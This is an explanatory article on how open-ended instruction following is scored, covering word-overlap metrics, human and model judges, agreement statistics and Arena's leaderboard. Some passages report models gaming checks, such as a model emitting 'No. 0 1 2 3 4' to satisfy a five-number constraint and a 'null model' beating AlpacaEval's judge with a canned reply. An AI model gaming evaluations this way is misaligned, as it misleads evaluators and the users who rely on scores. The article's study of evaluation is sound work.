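# Judging open-ended instruction following: human and model judges, and how chain of thought and ensembling change the scores

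## What an instruction-following score measures

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Instruction following is its ability to carry out written requests. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines this ability as parsing open-ended instructions correctly and meeting their stated requirements. Developers measure it by giving a model a set of test instructions and scoring its responses.

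A sum or a multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a program can compare the model's answer with it. Most everyday requests have no answer key. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model from OpenAI. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. An output is open-ended when many responses would be acceptable and no answer key exists. A person, a second language model (a "model judge") or a program that checks listed requirements then has to judge it.

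### From word overlap to model judges

*Human Response-Guided Evaluation of Instruction Following in Language Models* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes "What should I look for when buying a car?" among its everyday examples of brainstorming requests. A person might write the reference answer in advance as "Check the service history and take a long test drive," and a model might reply, "Compare insurance costs, fuel economy and safety ratings." A buyer could use either answer, but exact matching would give the model's reply a score of zero.

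Partial credit for shared words looks like the obvious repair, and for years researchers relied on it. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of measures that count the units (words, word pairs, longer sequences) which a machine-written summary shares with summaries written by people. In its simplest form, for single words, the measure is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{reference words that also occur in the output}}{\text{all words in the reference}}$$

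The reference answer about the car has ten words. The sensible reply shares only "and" with it and scores 0.1, while "Check the service history and take a long nap" shares eight words and scores 0.8.

Errors of this sort partly cancel over many texts. According to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems reliably, but a check on 2,500 summaries showed that it can hardly tell good summaries of the same document from mediocre ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a second weakness, which matters more for tracking progress. ROUGE agreed with human labelers on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from their baseline models, but on about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when both came from a better model they had trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues reported their main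 results as the share of summaries that people preferred to the reference. Ouyang and colleagues then made human preference the main metric for instructions of every kind.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to make them instead. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges are now standard in AI testing, though no one has shown them to be dependable everywhere. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested four of them on four benchmarks and found none uniformly reliable. It used only ten to sixteen items per benchmark, so its results are better evidence that weak spots exist than of how large they are.

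Word overlap with a human-written answer also predicts human preferences somewhat. Lyu and colleagues collected four human preferences for each of 1,752 pairs of responses and measured how often various methods picked the response that the annotators favoured. ROUGE, with a human-written answer as its reference, did so 60.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for GPT-4 without a reference, 66.2% for a judge built on the open model Llama-3.1-70B, 67.0% for one annotator compared with the other three, and 48.2% for random choice. These rates are not comparable with the 80% above, because the tasks and the way of counting agreement differ. ROUGE did better than the Llama judge on questions whose answer is in a supplied passage (70.3% to 64.8%) but worse on brainstorming (52.4% to 65.3%), so the case for model judges is strongest where the output is most open-ended.

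### Two procedures inside one number

Let x stand for an instruction, G(x) for the output of the system under test, and J(x, y) for the verdict, as a number, that the judge gives to output y. Over m test instructions the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J\big(x_i,\, G(x_i)\big)$$

G is the evaluated system, which includes both the model and the test-time procedure. The test-time procedure is everything that happens while the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay fixed, including the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any choice among several drafts.

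The judge J also has a test-time procedure. Zeng and colleagues treat a model judge as a base model combined with a prompting strategy, and their results support this. They gave GPT-4 pairs of outputs in which only one followed the instruction. With the same outputs and weights, GPT-4 picked the right one in 77.2% of cases, averaged over five subsets, when the prompt only asked for a preference, and in 83.7% when the prompt also listed general rules for the comparison.

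The inputs to J also vary. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one output on a scale, such as 1 to 10, without seeing another. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs for the same instruction and chooses the better one. The verdict is then J(x, G(x), B(x)), where B is a baseline or rival system, and the average is a win rate. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers both methods with R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where R is the result, the Cs are the candidate outputs, and n is 1 for pointwise scoring and 2 for pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs), while single grades can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. A judge may also use a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each marked as met or not met and sometimes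 weighted. The verdict is then usually the share of criteria met, or a pass only if all are met.

Two techniques can enter on either side of the formula. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text written before the final answer or verdict. Some models produce it when the prompt asks for it. Others have learned it in training, and thinking mode is the setting in which such a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. Ensembling means producing several outputs or several verdicts and combining them into one, by voting, averaging, selecting or merging. That makes four cases:

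- Chain of thought in G: with thinking mode on, the small open model Qwen3-4B met every rubric criterion on 41.1% of a set of complex requests, against 30.9% with it off, as Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (sampling settings and length limits differed as well).
- Ensembling in G: in one of their experiments Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries of a post and kept the one that an automatic scorer rated highest, a procedure called best-of-N.
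- Chain of thought in J: when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reason before it graded answers to maths questions, the trials in which it passed a wrong answer as correct fell from 14 of 20 to 6 of 20.
- Ensembling in J: *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) puts a panel of diverse models in the place of a single judge.

Changing the generation procedure, G, changes the text being judged, while changing the judging procedure, J, changes only the verdicts. Suppose a system's score rises from 60 to 66. If the developers turned on thinking mode in G, the outputs are new, and they may be better or may only suit this judge better. If the testers turned it on in J, the system hasn't changed. Since the score is 66 either way, reports need to state both procedures beside it before anyone compares it with another score.

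The two sides sometimes overlap in practice. Best-of-N needs a selector to pick which candidate goes to the final judge, and the selector can itself be a model judge. If it favors the same kinds of answers as J, then G tends to submit answers that J will score highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar risk, "evaluator entanglement", where related model judges are used in both training and testing.

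### Obedience, quality and preference

The formula doesn't specify what the judge has to decide. A score may measure whether the system followed the instruction, whether the answer is good, or whether people prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues collected all three judgments from their labelers, who marked whether an output satisfied the constraint in the instruction, graded its overall quality from 1 to 7, and gave the preferences on which the main metric was based.

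These can come apart on a single request. Take "In exactly two sentences, explain why the sky is blue", with three answers and invented results:

| Answer | Obeyed? | Quality of explanation, 1–10 | Votes from 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is blue because of sunlight. Sunlight makes it look blue." | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| "Sunlight contains every colour. Air scatters blue light much more strongly than red. Scattered blue therefore reaches your eyes from all over the sky." | No | 8 | 40 |
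| "Great question! The sky mirrors the oceans, which cover most of our planet. That is why it looks bluest at the seaside!" | No | 2 | 50 |

A program that counts sentences passes only the circular answer. A physicist grading the explanations would choose the second. Raters who don't know the physics and vote on impression may well choose the third, which is false but cheerful and confident. Depending on the grading instructions, the physicist could also take points off for the extra sentence, in which case the quality grade would partly measure instruction following.

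Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the automatic check. Three model judges gave that response an average of 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the question, whereas the model had scored 9.33 without the constraint. Among the frontier models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all the models tested both with and without constraints answered well without them. Some of the loss may be unavoidable when a constraint is awkward, but the five-number constraint did not require an answer this poor.

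Adherence scores can also fail to reflect quality when no model is gaming a check. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 story tasks. One task was to write a second-person story about an android maintenance worker on a generation ship, including the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and ending with a prescribed scene. Each model received every brief once in full and once in pieces over several turns. Model judges scored adherence to a checklist separately from writing quality, which they rated from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. In 180 pairs, the two stories had equal adherence scores. Among these pairs, stories from the full brief rated 0.24 points higher on structure and coherence, those from the piecemeal brief rated 0.36 points higher on originality, and craft ratings did not differ.

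Preference is the loosest of the three measures because raters decide for themselves what counts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model outputs and another to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then had models write in a cautious or an assertive tone and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in both cases, but missed more in the assertive texts. Overall ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, though the study could not determine whether sounding confident raised the ratings or better answers just seemed more confident.

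Zeng and colleagues note that people and model judges are also often drawn to engaging outputs that don't follow the instruction. They built 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often with a more engaging tone or better formatting. Their expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier collections of general preferences, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was higher partly because Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote every pair without an objectively better output. They could do this because whether an output follows an instruction often has a definite answer, while which of two decent replies someone prefers often doesn't.

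## Human judges: comparisons, ratings and leaderboards

People, like model judges, can score outputs one at a time (pointwise) or compare them in pairs. A pointwise grade can show whether an answer is good enough to use, but raters use the same scale differently. Suppose Ann gives two answers 6 and 5 out of 7, and Ben gives the same answers 4 and 3. They agree on which is better, but Ann's grades are two points higher. If Ann grades most of one system's outputs and Ben grades most of another's, Ann's leniency can raise the first system's average by up to two points relative to the second's. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because each rater applies the same standard to both outputs. But it doesn't record how much better the winner is, or whether either answer is good enough to use.

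Scores also depend on who the raters are. Crowdworkers cost less than experts and may resemble ordinary users more, but they can't always tell when an answer is wrong. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When the study replaced the single overall verdict with separate verdicts on several dimensions, model judges improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers did not. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers lacked the knowledge to answer even the more precise questions.

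Instructions to raters vary widely. Arena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of model answers, gives voters almost no guidance. On its *How It Works* page, it tells them to "decide which answer best fits your needs", which one voter may take to mean accuracy and another brevity. Professional studies usually ask raters for more, such as a written reason for each choice.

### Agreement and chance

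If two raters choose the same output in 80 of 100 pairs, their agreement is 80%, but some of those matches would have happened by luck. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o stands for the share of cases in which the two raters matched, and p_e for the share in which they would match if each kept the same overall mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. With two equally common verdicts, p_e is 0.5. The 94% agreement that Zeng and colleagues reached on their instruction-following pairs then becomes a kappa of 0.88, and the 66% for one of the earlier preference collections becomes 0.32.

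The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both raters prefer system A in 90% of pairs, random verdicts in that proportion would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 82% would therefore give a kappa of zero.

### Expert judgment in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts in the relevant occupation graded a public subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three samples per task, and three experts compared each sample with a human professional's work. The blinding was imperfect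 because OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, and won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That figure counts a tie as a full success, so it is higher than a win rate that counts ties as half. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5, however, lost mainly because of formatting.

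A loss doesn't show how bad the work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the grades were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's.

Such reversals are about as common as the ordinary disagreement between GDPval's experts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ as

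$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

The agreement measure gives 0 for opposite verdicts and 0.5 when one judge picks a winner and the other calls a tie. On this measure, experts had 70.8% agreement with each other and 65.7% agreement with an automated grader running on GPT-5. Because of the half credit, these percentages are not the share of identical verdicts.

Neither number corrects for chance agreement either. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less applicable because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa can handle ordered scores, and a correction would have been informative. GPT-4o beat the human in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked the model at random that often would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons, they would agree 52% of the time. Agreement in the study was highest for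 the weakest models. This may be because their work was easier to tell from a professional's, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest, but the lopsided verdicts would have raised agreement anyway.

The five-point gap between the grader and the experts is also larger than it looks. If chance agreement is about 50%, the experts were 20.8 points above chance and the grader 15.7, or about three-quarters as far. An automated grader could also score higher than the experts' 70.8%. In a simple model without ties, where each expert independently sides with the majority view with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.708 when q is about 0.82. A grader that always found the majority view would then match a single expert about 82% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for GDPval, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable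 for the automated grader.

### From votes to ranks on Arena

Experts who spend an hour on each comparison can't keep up with hundreds of models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, relies on large numbers of quick votes instead. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, which the site still uses. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before seeing their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names are visible don't count towards the rankings. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that public models usually have equal chances of appearing, though new and leading ones appear more often. A model joins the leaderboard when its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes.

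A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a single strength β and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The fit is a logistic regression that looks for the strengths under which all the recorded votes are most likely. Until December 2023 the site used online Elo ratings, which change after every game, as in chess. The research group LMSYS, which then ran it, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the new method made ratings much more stable. The leaderboard still shows strengths on the Elo scale, where

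$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a gap of 40 points, the exponent is −0.1, 10 to that power is 0.794, and 1/1.794 is 0.557. The higher-rated model should win about 56% of its votes against the other, which is a modest lead. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a gap of 400 points to 91%.

Rating each model with a single number requires preferences to be transitive. If A leads B by 40 points and B leads C by 40, the formula predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method also needs an unbiased sample of comparisons and a chain of matches linking every pair of models.

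The ratings come with confidence intervals. If the models are evenly matched and the opponents' ratings are treated as known, the standard error of a rating from n votes is roughly 347/√n points. At 1,000 votes that is 11 points, which makes the 95% interval about ±22 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 18,500 votes.

Arena has also shown a range of possible ranks since November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire rating interval is above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. With ratings of 1500, 1490 and 1460 and intervals of ±10, the first two models could each rank first or second, and the third can only be third. The rule is cautious, since two models 40 points apart with intervals of ±22 would have overlapping ranges of possible ranks, although a direct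 test would separate them (the difference is about 2.6 standard errors).

### Style control

In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, was ranking above models that many users thought were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation was responsible by adding style terms to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

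Here σ is the logistic function from the first formula, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weight that the regression gives to each difference. The four style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, LMSYS divided the difference by the sum, (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), and then normalised the result. Before normalisation, a difference of 20 tokens (word pieces) gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The new β estimates how a model would do if the two answers had the same style. Length-controlled win rates apply a similar idea to model judges.

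Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had one above 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, a slightly larger advantage than the 40-point lead in the example above. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from the length of the answers containing them.

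With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. These estimates are observational, so the regression can count some real quality as style. For example, a reasoning question may need a long explanation, and people may prefer the longer answer because it explains more.

Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. In these votes, people favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

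### Tone, confidence and errors

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked to be insulted. The effect of tone shrinks once the regression controls for the other features. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect (−0.004), although *From Lists to Emojis* reports a preference for emojis, lists, links and bold text. The two analyses cover different sets of judges, so both may be right.

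Flattery, unlike a cheerful tone, means praising a bad idea or agreeing with a false belief, so detecting it requires knowing what the user wrote. Chen and colleagues told their labelling model to ignore the users' messages, so the 64% doesn't measure the effect of undeserved praise. It does suggest that warmth alone helps a flattering answer.

A confident tone may help an answer by hiding its errors. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers overlooked more factual mistakes in assertive texts. Arena's voters don't have to check facts. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in making free votes look bad. The 52% is also not an error rate, because many of the disagreements may have been matters of taste.

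### Private variants and Llama 4

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues examined records of two million battles and scraped more from the site. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March. Arena published a score only for a version that the developer released. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

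Scores contain noise, so choosing the highest of several inflates the result. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the estimated strengths of N equally good variants, then for N of at least 2

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

for every k. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

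LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap. Noise alone could easily produce a gap of 17 points. But the overlap doesn't justify selective publication, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the smaller figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard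 errors above the mean. The gain is then about 14 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 52%. For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points.

This advantage fades as new votes come in after the release, but an advantage from real differences between variants lasts, as when a developer tries 27 styles and releases the one that voters like best. LMArena thinks testing variants this way is useful because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as fitting models to Arena instead of improving them. Their worry is reasonable because length strongly affects votes, though style control removes part of the incentive.

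They also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each defined "open". LMArena included all models with downloadable weights, while Singh and colleagues counted those that weren't fully open source separately, at 29.7%. Adding their two categories gives 38.6%.

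Access to Arena data could matter because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a model as the judge and includes no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many places a model would gain on the human leaderboard.

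Meta's Llama 4 release had already shown that tuning a model for voters can raise its rank. Its Maverick model reached second place on Arena in early April 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. The version on Arena was not the one they could download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules. Chen and colleagues later found that the customized version dropped in the ranking once they controlled for style and tone.

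Willison was disappointed that Arena's first answers to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address cherry-picking. Arena's April 2026 rules partly address it. A score based on votes from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and a developer that wants a score at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena reports the results for unreleased variants only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time.

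### Arena as a company

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025, and took its present name in January 2026. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, the latter at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised a further $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

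Arena's income comes from a paid service, launched in September 2025, that analyses how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026 and notes that it depends on how much customers use the service. AI developers are among those customers, so Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. No published evidence shows that this has changed a ranking. Outsiders can check part of the work because LMArena released its ranking code and Arena publishes some of the votes, but they can't see the results of private tests.

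In June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. It no longer ranks models only by votes. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking for factual accuracy from July 2026, which addresses one weakness of preference votes. Later that month Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models without requiring a person to read the new answers. It uses reward models trained on Arena users' votes to predict which answer people would prefer.

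## Model judges and win rates

Most model judges are simpler than the reward models behind Arena's AutoEvals: each is just a general-purpose language model with a prompt.

### From one verdict to a win rate

In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4 a user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. They tell it to judge the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be influenced by the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. A program then extracts the letter.

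One question was about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B both answered with a list of tips. GPT-4 compared the lists in both orders and each time chose the one that came first, on the grounds that it was more detailed.

Zheng and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. A system won only if GPT-4 preferred its answer both times, and inconsistent verdicts counted as a tie. Picking the order at random for each instruction takes half as many judgments, and the advantage of coming first roughly cancels out over a large test. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that running both orders dealt with the problem better than random assignment when the judge was strong.

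A program can also read the probability that the judge gave to each letter, so that a judge who is 70% sure of a system's answer adds 0.7 to its total instead of 1. The rule matters. In this invented example, the first two columns give the judge's probability that the system's answer is the better one:

| Instruction | System's answer first | System's answer second | Win only if preferred twice | Mean probability |
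|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 53.1% |

The same eight judgments give a win rate of 62.5% or 53.1%, depending on how it is calculated, so some researchers publish more than one version. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, reports an ordinary win rate, a discrete one and a length-controlled one for the same test.

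### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023) has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each turn from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's answer, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-3.5 7.94. GPT-4 already scored 8.99, so later models could beat it by only about one point.

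AlpacaEval uses 805 single instructions from five older collections and compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 won 95.3% of those comparisons, so this version also left little room for stronger models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and it averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins.

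Arena-Hard uses prompts meant to separate strong models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose them. They grouped 200,000 prompts from Arena into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts had a low average, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The judge writes its own answer first and then chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one.

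| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80 two-turn questions | 805 instructions | 500 prompts |
| Verdict | Grade from 1 to 10 | Probability of preferring the system | Five-step preference |
| Order of answers | Not applicable | Random | Both |
| Baseline | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 of March 2023 |
| Cost per system | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Pairs of models separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

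For the last row, Li and colleagues took 20 high-ranking models from April 2024, computed a 95% confidence interval for each score and counted the pairs whose intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench ranked the models in nearly the same order as Arena, with a correlation of 0.90, but its confidence intervals overlapped for most pairs. The AlpacaEval figure is for its length-controlled version.

All three tests have since become less useful. MT-Bench's scale has no room left at the top for better models. The official AlpacaEval leaderboard has had no update since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and its top entry is a "null model", a program that games the judge with a canned reply. Arena-Hard's baseline became too weak. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models, and the top ten all average more than 0.66 against the baseline, where 0.5 is parity.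 OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, leads with 0.79. A second version of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative ones.

Researchers who develop training methods still use the older tests because they are cheap and allow comparison with earlier papers. *Instruction Quality Matters* (August 2026), for example, reports MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. For leading models, attention has moved to Arena votes, professional tasks such as those in GDPval, and expert-written rubrics.

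### How closely GPT-4 matched people

The case for all three tests rests largely on the agreement study that Zheng and colleagues carried out with MT-Bench. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged at least 20 questions each, which produced about 3,000 votes. The study defined agreement as the chance that two judges, picked at random, give the same verdict on a random question. For the first turn of the conversations, the results were:

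| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The second turn gave similar figures (85% and 82% without ties, 66% and 67% with them).

The 85% agreement rate leaves out ties, including every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. That removes 484 of 1,343 comparisons, more than a third. Agreement also rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs were unequal. For a developer comparing two versions of the same model, 70% is probably a better estimate of agreement.

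As with GDPval's automated grader, a judge that sides with the majority matches individual people more often than they match each other, so GPT-4's small lead over the human figure doesn't show that it judges better than people. To allow for this, Zheng and colleagues also measured how often individual people agreed with the majority, which is the most that any judge could achieve on these votes. That maximum was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was within five points of the first figure but 15 points below the second, so it was much better at picking a winner than at recognising a tie.

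When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People judged the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained points that people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

*PRBench* (2025) found a similar match between models and experts on a different task. Two experts and several model judges marked which rubric criteria GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met on 101 professional tasks. The judge o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between the two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.54, so a recent model isn't necessarily as good a judge.

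### Length bias

AlpacaEval's developers checked their GPT-4 judge against crowdworkers' votes on about 650 pairs of answers, with four votes per pair. The judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time.

People and model judges both tend to favour longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the crowdworkers chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. A longer answer may cover more of what the user wanted, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

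Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges favor padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

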